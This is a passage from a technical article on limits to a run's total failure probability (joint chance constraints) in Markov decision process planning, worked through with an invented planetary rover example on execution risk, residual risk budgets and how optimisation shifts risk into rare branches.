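# Time inconsistency and uneven conditional risk under a limit on a run's total failure probability

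## What a limit on a run's total failure probability promises

A run-level failure bound is a limit, set before a run starts, on the probability that the run ever enters a failure state. Control theorists also call it a joint chance constraint, "joint" because it covers all the steps of the run together. Planners for robots, vehicles and spacecraft use such bounds when no plan can rule out failure. The bound doesn't restrict where in the run the risk falls, so a policy can meet it and still take very high risks after particular early events. A plan that was optimal at the start can also stop being optimal, or even allowed, when the same problem is posed again partway through the run. This is called time inconsistency.

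Space missions have long used limits of this kind. Before the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity reached the atmosphere, ground operators decided whether to correct the trajectory by checking whether the probability of a safe landing exceeded a threshold, according to *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014). The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so the tolerated failure probabilities were 9% and 4%. In *Safe Mission-Level Path Planning for Exploration of Lunar Shadowed Regions*, Lamarre, Malhotra and Kelly (2024) planned simulated drives for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole under a failure bound of 2%. A rover that breaks down in permanent shadow drains its battery while it waits for the fault to clear, and enough faults in a row will empty any battery. Requiring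 certain safety would rule out every drive into the shadow, so the planner has to accept some probability of failure.

### The model and the bound

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. In the lunar simulations of Lamarre and colleagues, a state consists of the rover's map cell, the time, the battery charge and the next scientific waypoint. The actions are to drive to a neighbouring cell, to wait, or to do the science at a waypoint. The randomness comes from faults, which occur on average once every five kilometres and stop the rover for ten hours each.

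A history is the sequence of states and actions up to the present. A policy is a rule that selects an action, possibly at random, after every possible history. Unlike a fixed list of actions, a policy can respond to events. Early events divide the run into branches, each consisting of all the continuations of one history. Before the rover departs, its policy specifies how it will act in every branch.

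To express safety, the modeller marks some states as failures: the rover has overturned, say, or its battery is flat. Write F for the set of failure states, s₀ for the starting state, π for the policy, N for the number of steps and Δ for the bound. The problem is then to

maximise E[ total reward | s₀, π ]

subject to P( sₜ ∈ F for some t ≤ N | s₀, π ) ≤ Δ.

The probability on the left of the second line is the policy's prior risk, which is its total failure probability, calculated before the run starts. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, calls Δ the risk budget.

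With an explicit bound, the person responsible for the system states the tolerated probability of failure directly, and the planner maximises reward within that limit. An alternative is to attach a large negative reward to failure and let an ordinary planner avoid it. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, object that one cannot tell from the size of the penalty how probable failure will be under the resulting policy. They also give the example of a chemical plant that may explode, where it seems wrong to measure the loss of human lives on the same scale as the plant's yield.

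### Turning the probability into an expected cost

The constraint is awkward to compute with as it stands. Standard methods for Markov decision processes add up quantities step by step, whereas "failure at some step" is a property of the whole run. Geibel and Wysotzki remove the difficulty by a change of bookkeeping. Let failure end the run, and charge a cost of 1 at that moment and 0 everywhere else. A run that fails then costs exactly 1 in total, and a run that does not fail costs nothing. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 equals the probability that it is 1, so

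P( failure at some step ) = E[ c₁ + c₂ + … + c_N ],

where cₜ is the charge at step t. Suppose that a run has three steps, with failure probabilities of 1%, 2% and 3% for a rover that has survived so far. The expected charge is 0.01 at the first step, 0.99 × 0.02 at the second and 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.03 at the third. The sum is about 5.9%, which is also what one gets by subtracting the chance of surviving all three steps from 1.

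The bound is now a limit on an expected sum of penalties, which makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process, a well-studied type. Shi, Karapetyan and colleagues (2022) did this conversion in *Risk-aware UAV-UGV Rendezvous with Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Process* for a drone that must decide when to meet a ground vehicle and recharge. They added an out-of-charge state, a penalty of 1 for entering it, and a final state where every run ends. They then solved the problem as a linear programme whose variables are the expected numbers of times the drone takes each action in each state. The failure bound adds one linear inequality to this programme.

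The equality between expected total cost and failure probability depends on the rule that failure ends the run. Suppose instead that a rover can slide into a forbidden zone, climb out and slide in again, with a cost of 1 each time. If 1% of runs enter the zone, ten times each, the expected cost is 0.1 although the failure probability is only 1%. A planner that limits the expected cost to 0.05 would reject this policy, even though it meets a 5% limit on failure probability. The error is always on the cautious side, because the expected number of failures is never less than the probability of at least one.

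Ono and colleagues accepted that error in exchange for easier computation. In a path-planning problem with obstacles and 50 time steps, they compared the expected count of violations with the share of failures in 10,000 simulated runs. Under a bound of 10%, the expected count was 8.70% and the simulated failure rate was 8.05%. Under a bound of 0.1%, the figures were 0.09% and 0.06%. The gap is small in absolute terms, though the last figure rests on about six failures. Later work made the approximation unnecessary. In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) add a binary flag to the state, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 when the system first leaves the safe set. The expected value of the flag at the end of the run is then the probability that the run stayed safe, even if the run continues after a violation. For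 catastrophic failures, it is usually enough to treat failure as the end of the run. Ayton and Williams (2018) do this in *Vulcan*, a planning algorithm for very large problems of this type. They note that the assumption is not strictly necessary but lets them avoid the question of how an agent should act after it has failed.

Discounting breaks the equality by making the expected cost understate the probability of failure. Many reinforcement-learning methods multiply a cost incurred t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes the limit on expected discounted cost as one of the most popular formulations in the field. With γ = 0.99, a failure at step 50 counts as only about 0.6 of a failure. A policy with an 8% chance of failing at that step would have an expected discounted cost of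 about 4.8% and pass a 5% limit. Geibel and Wysotzki therefore set the discount factor for risk to 1, whatever the factor for reward.

### Limits on single steps

Designers can also limit the probability of failure at each step separately. Schmid and colleagues (2023) explain that this is popular for systems with no planned end because, under mild assumptions, the probability of never failing over an infinite run is zero, so no policy could satisfy a run-level bound. For runs of fixed length, they argue that a guarantee on the entire trajectory is generally more meaningful. Even under a 1% limit per step, a rover that uses the whole allowance at each of 50 steps has a 39% chance of being lost on the way, assuming the risks are independent.

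The designer could keep the total within 5% by allowing 0.1% at each of the 50 steps, because the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). But if forty of the steps cross flat ground, most of their allowance goes unused, and the planner cannot use it for the ten steps through a boulder field. A run-level bound lets the planner put the tolerated risk where it earns the most reward, which is the main attraction of such bounds and also the source of the difficulties below.

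Per-step limits alone do not prevent risk from concentrating in some branches either. In Wachi and colleagues' expected form, the limit at each step applies to the average over all runs from the start, so a step with an average risk of 1% may carry no risk in nine branches out of ten and 10% in the tenth. Their survey also lists stricter forms, in which the cost at every step must stay below its threshold with probability one.

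### The rover example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A rover leaves its base to collect samples, and its operators have limited the run's total failure probability to 5%. The weather is clear with probability 0.9, and there is a dust storm with probability 0.1. The rover observes the weather shortly after departure and then takes either a careful or a fast route. Failure means that the rover is lost, which ends the run.

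| Weather | Probability | Route | Expected reward | Risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.9 | Careful | 10 | 1% |
| Clear | 0.9 | Fast | 10.5 | 6% |
| Dust storm | 0.1 | Careful | 2 | 1% |
| Dust storm | 0.1 | Fast | 10 | 40% |

Each reward is already an average over runs that succeed and runs that lose the rover, so multiplying the fast route's value of 10 in the storm by its 0.6 chance of success would count the failures twice. If a lost rover brings back nothing, a successful run on that route must be worth about 10/0.6, or 16.7.

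The way an objective counts failed runs can change which policy is best. The standard formulation, which minimises expected cost over all runs, can favour deliberate failure. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026) give an example with a single decision in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*. One action costs nothing and always fails; the other costs 1 and succeeds half the time. The required probability of success is 25%. The standard planner chooses each action half the time, deliberately failing in half the runs, because this just meets the requirement at half the cost of always trying. If the planner minimises expected cost over successful runs only, always trying is also optimal, and it doubles the chance of success to 50%. In the rover example, the fast route has a higher average return even after losses, so any concentration of risk there will not come from an incentive to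 choose low-cost failure.

A policy for the rover names a route for clear weather and a route for the storm, or probabilities of choosing each. Its prior risk is

0.9 × (risk in clear weather) + 0.1 × (risk in the storm),

and the bound requires this sum to be at most 5%. Taking the careful route in both cases gives 1%, so the requirement can be met with room to spare.

The bound limits that weighted average, calculated once, before anyone knows the weather. If the operators sent out a thousand such rovers under a policy that meets the bound, they should expect to lose no more than fifty. The bound does not fix how those losses divide between the roughly nine hundred rovers that meet clear skies and the roughly one hundred that meet a storm. If the other branches are safe enough, a branch that occurs with probability p can carry a risk of up to Δ/p. For the storm that is 50%, and an event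 with a probability of 5% or less could lead to certain loss without breaking the bound.

Two separate problems follow. The first is that risk can differ greatly between branches. This is a property of a single policy, and anyone can check for it before departure by calculating the execution risk (the probability of failing from now on, given the history so far) in each branch. Lamarre and colleagues warn that a plan that respects a risk threshold at its starting point may still contain overly risky points later, and their planner discards such points during the search.

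The other problem appears when someone replans during the run, which is ordinary practice. The lunar planner, for example, looks for a new plan after each fault. At the start, the 5% bound applies to the average failure probability over clear weather and storm. Once the storm has arrived, the same 5% applies to the storm alone, and the original plan may violate it. The new plan can then contradict the old one even though the model included the storm from the beginning. Operators who never replan avoid this contradiction, but their rover still faces whatever risk the original plan assigned to the storm.

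## Calculating the risk that remains after each history

The run-level bound restricts only the prior risk. To see how a policy's risk varies between histories, one has to calculate its execution risk after each one. Ayton and Williams define execution risk for problems in which the system always knows its state, so it covers only failures at later steps. ER(h) denotes the execution risk of a fixed policy after a history h without failure. At the start, the history contains only the starting state s₀, so ER(s₀) is the prior risk and the run-level bound is ER(s₀) ≤ Δ.

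### The recursion with observed states

The calculation runs backward from the end. After the last step nothing more can go wrong, so the execution risk there is 0. At any earlier history, let r be the probability that the policy's next action leads straight to failure. Otherwise the run moves to some safe state s′, with probability p(s′), and the history grows to h′. Then

ER(h) = r + Σ p(s′) ER(h′),

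where the sum covers the safe next states only. Their probabilities add up to 1 − r, because the remaining r belongs to failure. Dividing by 1 − r turns them into probabilities given survival, and the equation becomes

ER(h) = r + (1 − r) × (average of ER(h′) over the runs that survive this step).

Khonji uses a version of this form. The factor 1 − r excludes runs that fail now from the risk of later steps.

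Take the policy "careful if clear, fast in a storm" for the rover. Of the fixed pairs of routes that meet the 5% bound, it earns the most. After clear weather the execution risk is 1%, and after a storm it is 40%. Observing the weather carries no risk of its own, so r = 0 at that step and

ER(s₀) = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%.

The policy meets the limit. The 40% is an intermediate result of the same calculation, so computing the prior risk by recursion also gives the execution risk of every branch.

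The recursion also works inside a branch. Suppose the fast route in the storm has two stretches, a slope with a 25% risk and then a boulder field with a 20% risk for a rover that has survived the slope. The total risk is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 40%, but a planner that considered only the slope would calculate 25%. Ayton and Williams raise this objection to planning over a shortened horizon. They argue that such a planner can keep to its limit over the steps it considers, but can't guarantee anything about the whole run without an estimate of the risk beyond those steps.

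The number of values the recursion must store depends on the problem. If the risk and the policy's later actions depend only on the current state and the time, all histories that reach the same state at the same step share one execution risk. Khonji's algorithm merges these histories, which makes the search much smaller. Ayton and Williams keep every history separate because they consider problems such as an underwater vehicle exploring the oceans of Europa. Each sample the vehicle takes changes its model of the surroundings, and its uncertainty about its position grows with time, so the risk of its next move depends on the places it has visited and their order.

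They also found a way to calculate execution risk forward along single paths. For a path that never fails, let S be the product of the survival probabilities of its steps. The odds of failure along the path are (1 − S)/S. The average of these odds over all runs, with failed runs counted as 0, equals the execution risk. In the rover example, the storm path has odds of 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The rover takes that path and survives in 6% of runs, so the path contributes 4%. The clear-weather path has odds of 0.01/0.99, and the rover takes it and survives in 89.1% of runs, so it contributes 0.9%. The sum is again 4.9%.

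The forward method lets a planner examine one path without knowing the rest of the policy. If the odds on every surviving path are at most Δ, the policy meets the bound. A policy can also meet the bound without satisfying this condition. The rover's policy meets its 5% bound even though the odds on its storm path are far above 5%.

### When the state is hidden

A rover usually estimates its position from wheel turns and camera images, so its position remains somewhat uncertain. Planners model this with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, in which the agent sees observations that depend on the hidden state. From its history, the agent computes a belief, which is a probability for each state. *ConstrainedZero* (2024), which presents a planning method for such problems, explains that any POMDP can be turned into an ordinary Markov decision process by treating the belief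 as the state. Execution risk is then a function of the belief.

Hidden states add a complication, because the system may have failed without knowing it. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, gave a systematic derivation of execution risk for this setting. Let r(b) be the total probability that the belief b assigns to failure states. The recursion is

ER(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σ P_safe(o) ER(b′).

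The sum is over the possible next observations o. P_safe(o) is the probability of observing o among runs that are still safe at b, and b′ is the belief obtained by starting from only those safe runs and updating on the action and the observation. The formula therefore excludes failed runs in two places. The factor 1 − r(b) removes them from the total, and the failed states are dropped from b before it is used to predict what comes next.

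Santana and colleagues present their derivation as an improvement on how earlier work on constrained POMDPs handled such bounds. A constrained POMDP is a constrained Markov decision process with hidden states. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* gives the example of a surveillance task with a ceiling on energy use. Adding up expected costs step by step is right for energy, but it overstates the probability of failure if a run can continue after failing, because the sum doesn't condition each step on the run having survived so far.

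Suppose a rover must keep out of a zone whose edge it can't see. After the first stretch, it has a 10% chance of being inside. If it is inside, it stays inside, and if it is outside, it has a 5% chance of entering on the second stretch. The probability of ever entering is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 14.5%. Adding the probabilities of being inside after each stretch gives 10% + 14.5% = 24.5%, which counts early entries twice. Including the factor 1 − r without correcting the belief still gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.145, or about 23%. The calculation is correct only if it removes the cases where the rover is already inside from the belief before the second stretch, which leaves the 5% chance of entering.

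Removing the failed states also changes how probable each observation is. Suppose a slip sensor, read after the second stretch, gives a warning 80% of the time inside the zone and 10% of the time outside. Over all rovers, the chance of a warning is 0.145 × 0.8 + 0.855 × 0.1, or about 20%. Among rovers that were outside after the first stretch, it is 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1, or 13.5%. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2022) point out in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* that the planner must therefore use one distribution of future observations for the reward and another for the failure bound, which complicates the algorithms considerably. They propose a different constraint that carries unsafe states forward along with the safe ones, so that one distribution serves both.

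### How much risk a survivor may still take

Once a rover has survived part of its run, its operators may ask how much more risk it can take without breaking the original bound. Let the first step carry a risk r, and let x be the execution risk of a rover that survives it. The recursion gives a prior risk of r + (1 − r)x. Requiring this to be at most Δ and solving for x gives

x ≤ (Δ − r) / (1 − r).

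The right-hand side is the residual budget. With a bound of 5% and a 3% chance of failure in the first step, it is 0.02/0.97, or 2.06%. This is slightly more than 5% − 3% = 2%, because only 97% of rovers survive the first step. If the operators instead gave every survivor a new 5% budget, the total failure probability would be 3% + 0.97 × 5% = 7.85%.

The residual budget after survival can't exceed the original bound. Subtracting it from Δ gives

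Δ − (Δ − r)/(1 − r) = r(1 − Δ)/(1 − r),

which is never negative. The same inequality holds for the execution risk of any fixed policy, with the prior risk in place of Δ. Surviving a dangerous step is good news, since part of the danger is over and the rover wasn't among its victims. On the fast route through the storm, a rover that gets down the slope sees its risk fall from 40% to 20%.

The formula extends to several steps. If S is the probability of surviving all the steps so far, the residual budget is 1 − (1 − Δ)/S. After three steps that each carry a 1% risk of failure, S is about 0.970, and a rover that started with a 5% budget has 2.09% left.

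All this treats the survivors as one group. If they have observed different things, such as different weather, the formula limits only their average. With the careful route in clear weather, the clear branch uses 0.9 × 1% = 0.9 percentage points of the 5%. The storm branch can then have an execution risk of up to

(5% − 0.9%) / 0.1 = 41%.

A rover's remaining risk can exceed the bound only if the rover learns something besides its own survival that distinguishes its branch from others, such as the arrival of a storm.

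The residual budget of a branch depends on what the policy would have done in branches that didn't occur. If the policy took the fast route in clear weather, that branch alone would contribute 0.9 × 6% = 5.4% to the total failure probability, and no choice in the storm could bring the total under 5%. A controller in the storm needs a record of the plan for clear weather, or a stored allowance calculated from it, because it can't work out its allowance from the storm's risks alone.

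### How often a run can reach a high risk

Suppose an observer follows one run of a fixed policy and recalculates its failure probability after each event, setting it to 1 if the run fails. The resulting sequence is a martingale, which means that its expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. This follows from the recursion, because the value jumps to 1 with probability r and otherwise moves to ER(h′), and the expected value of these outcomes is ER(h). On the slope in the storm, the value rises from 40% to 100% with probability 0.25 and falls to 20% with probability 0.75, so its expected next value is 40%.

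Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli (2013), in *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management*, use this property to characterise the policies that meet a bound, for systems that move continuously under continual random disturbance. They show that a policy meets the bound exactly when there is a martingale that starts at Δ, stays between 0 and 1, and equals 1 at the end of every run that fails. They interpret the martingale's value at any moment as the risk tolerated at that moment.

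Their construction adds the unused part of the bound to the policy's conditional failure probability and freezes the sum if it reaches 1. The rover policy leaves 0.1 percentage points unused, so its tolerance starts at 5% and moves to 1.1% in clear weather or 40.1% in a storm. Weighted by the probability of each kind of weather, these two values average 5%.

Huynh and colleagues argue that a controller should require a higher probability of safety when obstacles surround the system and can accept a lower one in open ground. Their martingale condition doesn't guarantee this, because it constrains only the average of the tolerances. A tolerance of 40.1% in the storm satisfies the condition but allows more risk where they recommend less.

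The martingale property does limit how often a run can get into serious danger. Choose a level λ and consider the runs whose failure probability ever reaches it. At the moment when such a run first reaches λ, it will go on to fail with probability at least λ. These runs alone therefore contribute at least λ × P(the run ever reaches λ) to the prior risk, which is at most Δ. Hence

P(the run ever reaches λ) ≤ Δ/λ.

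For a bound of 5% and a level of 40%, at most 12.5% of runs can reach the level. This includes runs that jump straight to failure, since their value becomes 1. Under the rover policy, the 10% of runs that meet a storm reach the level, as do the 0.9% that lose the rover in clear weather, for a total of 10.9%, which is within the limit.

The limit is weak for moderate levels of danger, since up to half of all runs may reach an execution risk of 10%. No general argument can give a tighter bound, because a policy could send 12.5% of its runs into a branch with a 40% risk and take no risk elsewhere, for a prior risk of exactly 5%.

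Once a rover is in the storm, it has a 40% chance of being lost, so the 12.5% figure is no longer useful to its operator. The limit also doesn't restrict which circumstances lead to the high risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman raise a related objection to bounds imposed only at the start of a run, which average over trajectories from different future beliefs without accounting for which belief each trajectory came from.

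The limit also assumes that the policy stays the same for the whole run. If someone replaces the policy halfway, the failure probability can jump for a reason that the recursion did not average over. Another assumption is that the model's probabilities are right. If storms came twice as often as in the model, the same policy would lose 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 40% = 8.8% of rovers, and the 5% bound from which the limit follows would no longer hold.

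### Avoidable risk

A high execution risk may result from a choice that the policy is about to make, or from a situation that no policy could improve. To tell the two cases apart, one calculates the lowest execution risk that any policy could achieve from the same history. The recursion is the same as before, except that at each history one takes the action that gives the smallest result:

L(h) = the minimum over actions of [ r + Σ p(s′) L(h′) ].

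The avoidable risk is ER(h) − L(h). *Recovery Policies for Safe Exploration of Lunar* (2023) calculates what amounts to L for a solar-powered lunar rover that can be delayed by random faults. It looks for the policy that maximises the probability of reaching a safe region from any feasible starting state, and one minus that probability is the lowest achievable risk.

For the policy that takes the careful route in clear weather and the fast route in a storm, the figures are as follows.

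| History | Probability | Execution risk | Lowest achievable risk | Avoidable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before departure | 1 | 4.9% | 1% | 3.9 points |
| Clear weather observed | 0.9 | 1% | 1% | 0 |
| Storm observed | 0.1 | 40% | 1% | 39 points |

The careful route avoids nearly all of the risk in the storm, but it may not be worth taking because its reward is 2, compared with 10 for the fast route.

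When a rover breaks down in the shadow, even the best continuation fails 30% of the time. Its execution risk is 30% and its avoidable risk is zero. An alarm set at 20% execution risk would go off for both this rover and the one in the storm, although only the storm rover has a safer option left.

An earlier decision may still be to blame for the breakdown's consequences. If the rover chose to enter the shadow, with a 10% chance of such a fault, then by entering it accepted a 3% risk that it could have avoided by staying out. Avoidable risk tends to disappear as a run goes on. Averaged over what may happen next, the lowest achievable risk stays the same if the policy takes the safest action and can only rise if it takes another. Execution risk stays the same on average under any fixed policy, so avoidable risk, which is the gap between the two, can only shrink on average. The gap is 39 points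 before the storm rover chooses its route. It is zero once the rover is on the fast route with no way back, and a check that began then would classify the entire 40% as bad luck. Anyone who measures avoidable risk therefore has to do so before each decision.

In large problems a planner can't explore every branch, so it has to estimate L for the branches it hasn't reached. The algorithm of Santana and colleagues uses an estimate that never exceeds the true value, so it can discard a branch early if the risk is too high even with this estimate. Zhitnikov and Indelman observe that an action that passes such a test may still break the bound, so the planner has to check it again later.

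The danger of underestimating risk is greatest if the search stops early. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) gives an example in which two states count as failures and the probability of reaching them is limited to 2/3. The search stops before exploring one branch and estimates the risk of its preferred policy as 1/4, the probability of reaching just one of the two states. To prevent such mistakes, the paper's own algorithm tracks an upper bound on the risk that the agent needs to take.

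### Histories that have already failed

A limit on execution risk has to exclude histories in which the run has already failed, because the failure probability after such a history is 1 whatever the policy does next. Requiring this probability to stay below 40% after every history would rule out every policy with any chance of failure. Even the careful route would break the rule in 1% of runs. Ayton and Williams therefore need to define execution risk only for histories made up of safe states.

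With hidden states, the history may not reveal whether the run has failed, so the condition that it has not failed must enter through the belief. In the forbidden zone example, about 58% of the rovers whose slip sensor gives a warning after the second stretch are inside the zone. The recursion uses a lower figure of about 30%, which is the share among the warned rovers that were still outside after the first stretch. If the run ends there, a 40% limit on execution risk would accept this situation, although a rover that receives the warning has probably already failed.

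## How optimisation moves risk from one branch to another

Under the policy that takes the careful route in clear weather and the fast route in a storm, the rover's execution risk is 1% in clear weather and 40% in a storm. This difference comes from maximising the reward under a limit on the average risk, not from any request by the operators. With only two routes and two kinds of weather, one can check every case by hand.

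| Route in clear weather | Route in a storm | Prior risk | Expected reward | Meets the 5% bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 1% | 9.2 | Yes |
| Careful | Fast | 4.9% | 10.0 | Yes |
| Fast | Careful | 5.5% | 9.65 | No |
| Fast | Fast | 9.4% | 10.45 | No |

Without a bound, the planner would take the fast route in both kinds of weather. To get the total failure probability below 5%, it has to give up one of the two fast routes, and it gives up the one in clear weather. This lowers the risk from 6% to 1% for nine rovers in ten, while the tenth still faces 40%.

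### The price of risk

In the storm, the fast route adds 8 to the reward and 39 percentage points to the risk, or about 20.5 units of reward per unit of failure probability (8/0.39). In clear weather, it adds 0.5 to the reward and 5 points to the risk, or 10 units of reward per unit of failure probability (0.5/0.05). The planner takes the risk in the storm because each unit of risk adds about twice as much reward there.

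The probability of the branch does not affect the ratio of extra reward to extra risk. Storms occur in one run out of ten, so taking the fast route in a storm adds 0.1 × 8 to the expected reward of the whole run and 0.1 × 0.39 to the prior risk. The factor of 0.1 cancels in the ratio. The level of risk does not matter either. One rover with an extra risk of 40 points uses as much of the budget as eight rovers with an extra 5 points each, so the planner has no reason to prefer the second arrangement unless it yields more reward.

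A Lagrange multiplier gives the same answer in a form that works for much larger problems. The planner drops the constraint and instead charges an amount λ for each failure, so that it maximises

E[ total reward ] − λ × (prior risk).

Both terms are averages over the branches, so the planner can now treat each branch separately. In the storm, the fast route is worth 10 − 0.40λ and the careful route 2 − 0.01λ, so the fast route is better while λ is below 20.5. In clear weather, the fast route is worth 10.5 − 0.06λ and the careful route 10 − 0.01λ, so the fast route is better only while λ is below 10. A planner that raises λ from 0 therefore starts with the fast route in both kinds of weather and switches to the careful route in clear weather at λ = 10. This switch reduces the prior risk from 9.4% to 4.9%, which meets the bound, so the planner can stop just above 10 and keep the fast route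 in the storm.

The bound reduces risk first in the branches where taking risk improves the objective least, and it never makes a branch riskier than it would be without the bound. Risk moves from one branch to another only in comparison with some other policy that also meets the bound, such as one that spreads the same total risk more evenly.

Adding a safer alternative to the fast route in the storm may not change the plan. Suppose the rover also had a medium route there, with a reward of 6 and a risk of 10%. Switching from the careful route to the medium one adds 4 to the reward and 9 percentage points to the risk, which is about 44 in reward per unit of added risk (4/0.09). Switching from the medium route to the fast one adds another 4 to the reward and 30 points to the risk, or about 13.3 per unit. That is still more than the 10 per unit available in clear weather, and the risk limit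 leaves room for it, so the planner again sends the rover down the fast route in the storm.

### Searching for the right charge

The charge λ is a penalty on failure, so Geibel and Wysotzki's objection applies to it, that the size of a penalty does not show how often the system will fail. The dual method of Ono and colleagues addresses this by calculating the risk that results from each λ and adjusting λ accordingly. For a fixed λ, ordinary dynamic programming finds the best policy, working backward from the last step. The algorithm first checks whether the best policy with no charge already meets the bound, and whether any policy can meet it. If a search is needed, a standard root-finding routine can approximate the λ at which the risk crosses the bound, because the prior risk never rises when λ increases. Each round keeps one λ whose policy slightly breaks the bound and one whose policy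 meets it, and the algorithm finally returns the policy that meets the bound. The search typically took 10 to 30 rounds.

A 2014 test of the method simulated a Mars landing over real terrain, a square two kilometres wide divided into four million cells. Three stages of control correct the projected landing point, the first by up to 3,000 metres and the last by up to 6, and each stage adds a random error. Landing on a steep slope or a rock counts as failure. The method minimises the expected distance that the rover must drive after landing to visit a set number of scientific targets. When the failure probability is limited to 1%, the lander aims for a spot near one of the targets, with an expected drive of 637.81 metres and a failure probability of 0.990%. When the limit is 0.1%, it aims near a different target with fewer obstacles around it, and the expected drive grows by about 7 metres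 to 644.82 metres.

Under the 1% bound the multiplier is about 725, so the planner treats a failed landing as equivalent to 725 metres of driving. No engineer would specify such a figure, and it depends on both the terrain and the bound. But because the same penalty applies at every stage and from every projected landing point, the planner will accept an extra percentage point of risk wherever this saves more than about 7 metres of driving.

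### Why the exact optimum may be random

Under the 0.1% bound, the Mars policy failed with a probability of only 0.016%. Ono and colleagues attributed the unused risk to a sudden change in the best aiming point, which moves from one target to the other when λ passes about 800. The risk drops at the same point, so no value of λ gives a risk close to 0.1%. The rover's risk also jumps, from 9.4% to 4.9% at λ = 10, so no value of λ gives exactly 5%.

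The true optimum can be better than the returned policy by at most λ times the unused part of the risk bound. For the Mars landing, this is about 801 × 0.00084, or 0.67 metres. For the rover, it is 10 × 0.001, or 0.01 units of reward.

A randomised policy can gain the last 0.01 of expected reward. At λ = 10 the two routes in clear weather are equally good, so the planner can mix them without loss. Taking the fast route with probability 1/45 in clear weather adds another 0.1 percentage points to the prior risk, bringing it to exactly 5%, and raises the expected reward to 10.01, the highest of any policy that meets the bound.

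The gain from randomising is trivial here because the fast route in the storm already uses almost all of the budget. Under a 4% bound it would not fit, and careful/careful would be the only one of the four fixed pairs of routes left, with a reward of 9.2. A rover that took the fast route in 77% of storms and the careful route in the rest would meet the 4% bound and earn about 9.8. Randomising does not reduce the risk for the rovers that end up on the fast route, which is still 40%.

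Randomisation also lets us measure the risk transfer. If the rover mixed its routes so that it faced a 5% risk in each kind of weather, it would take the fast route in 80% of clear runs and about 10% of storms, and its expected reward would be 9.64. The exact optimum moves 3.5 percentage points of prior risk from clear weather to the storm. Each point adds about 0.105 more reward in the storm than in clear weather, so the expected reward rises by 0.37, to 10.01.

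In some problems, no deterministic policy is optimal. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) gives an example in which the optimal policy leaves the starting state with probability 0.2. A deterministic policy can only stay there forever or leave for certain.

Allowing randomisation also makes the calculation easier. The planner can take extra risks in order of their gain per unit of risk, then take the first one that doesn't fit with only some probability. If it must take each extra risk whole or not at all, it faces a packing problem, and the best combination may leave out the risk with the highest gain per unit. Ayton and Williams point out that randomised policies for constrained Markov decision processes can be computed in a time that grows moderately with the size of the problem, whereas finding the best deterministic policy is NP-complete,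 so no known method solves all large cases quickly. They still look for deterministic policies, because randomised ones are hard to execute reliably, particularly with several agents, and mission staff find deterministic ones easier to interpret and repeat.

### How much risk a rare branch can take

The storm's 40% is close to the 41% that the bound permits there. For a branch of any probability p, with a risk of 1% in the rest of the run, the same calculation gives a limit on the execution risk x:

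x ≤ (5% − (1 − p) × 1%) / p,

which is the same as 1% + 4%/p.

| Probability of the branch | Highest execution risk the bound permits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 21% |
| 0.1 | 41% |
| 0.05 | 81% |
| below about 0.04 | no limit |

The ceiling on a branch's conditional risk rises quickly as the branch becomes rarer, while the reward gained per unit of that risk stays the same. If storms came in only 4% of runs, a planner could even choose to lose the rover for certain whenever there was a storm. Suppose the rover could make a one-way drive in a storm, sending back data worth 30 before it broke down for good. Compared with the careful route, the drive earns an extra 28 for 99 points of risk, or about 28 per unit of failure probability, which is more than any other use of the risk budget in the example earns. The prior risk would be 0.96% from runs without storms plus 4% from storms, or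 4.96%, which is within the bound.

The rare event could also be good luck. If we add 10 to both of the storm's rewards and call the branch a rare mineral find on a crater wall, the careful route earns 12 and the climb up the wall earns 20, with the same risks of 1% and 40%. The rover earns the extra 10 on either route, so it doesn't affect the choice. The climb still earns 8 more, or 20.5 per unit of added failure probability, and the planner sends the rover up the wall. The policy therefore exposes the rover that already has the best prospects to forty times the risk of the others.

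A higher reward in one branch can also loosen the limit on risk in another if the bound depends on the reward. Ayton and Williams allow this because mission designers accept more risk for a mission that promises much more. Their bound is a function of the policy's expected reward that rises either in a straight line or less and less steeply. Suppose the rover's bound is 0.5% for each unit of expected reward. The policy that earns 10.0 then has a bound of 5%, as before. If a richer sample site raises the careful route's reward in clear weather from 10 to 12, the expected reward becomes 11.8 and the bound 5.9%. The ceiling on risk in the storm rises from 41% to 50%, although nothing about the storm has changed.

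This coupling between branches also makes large problems hard, because a planner can't settle one branch without knowing the others. Ayton and Williams avoid this by using the condition on the odds of failure along each single path, but risk can then no longer move freely between branches. With a limit of 5% on every path, the rover could take neither fast route, because the odds of failure are 6.4% in clear weather and 67% in the storm. It would earn 9.2 instead of 10.0. In their 2018 experiments, the average loss was on the order of a few percent on problems small enough to solve exactly.

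### Risk allocation along a single plan

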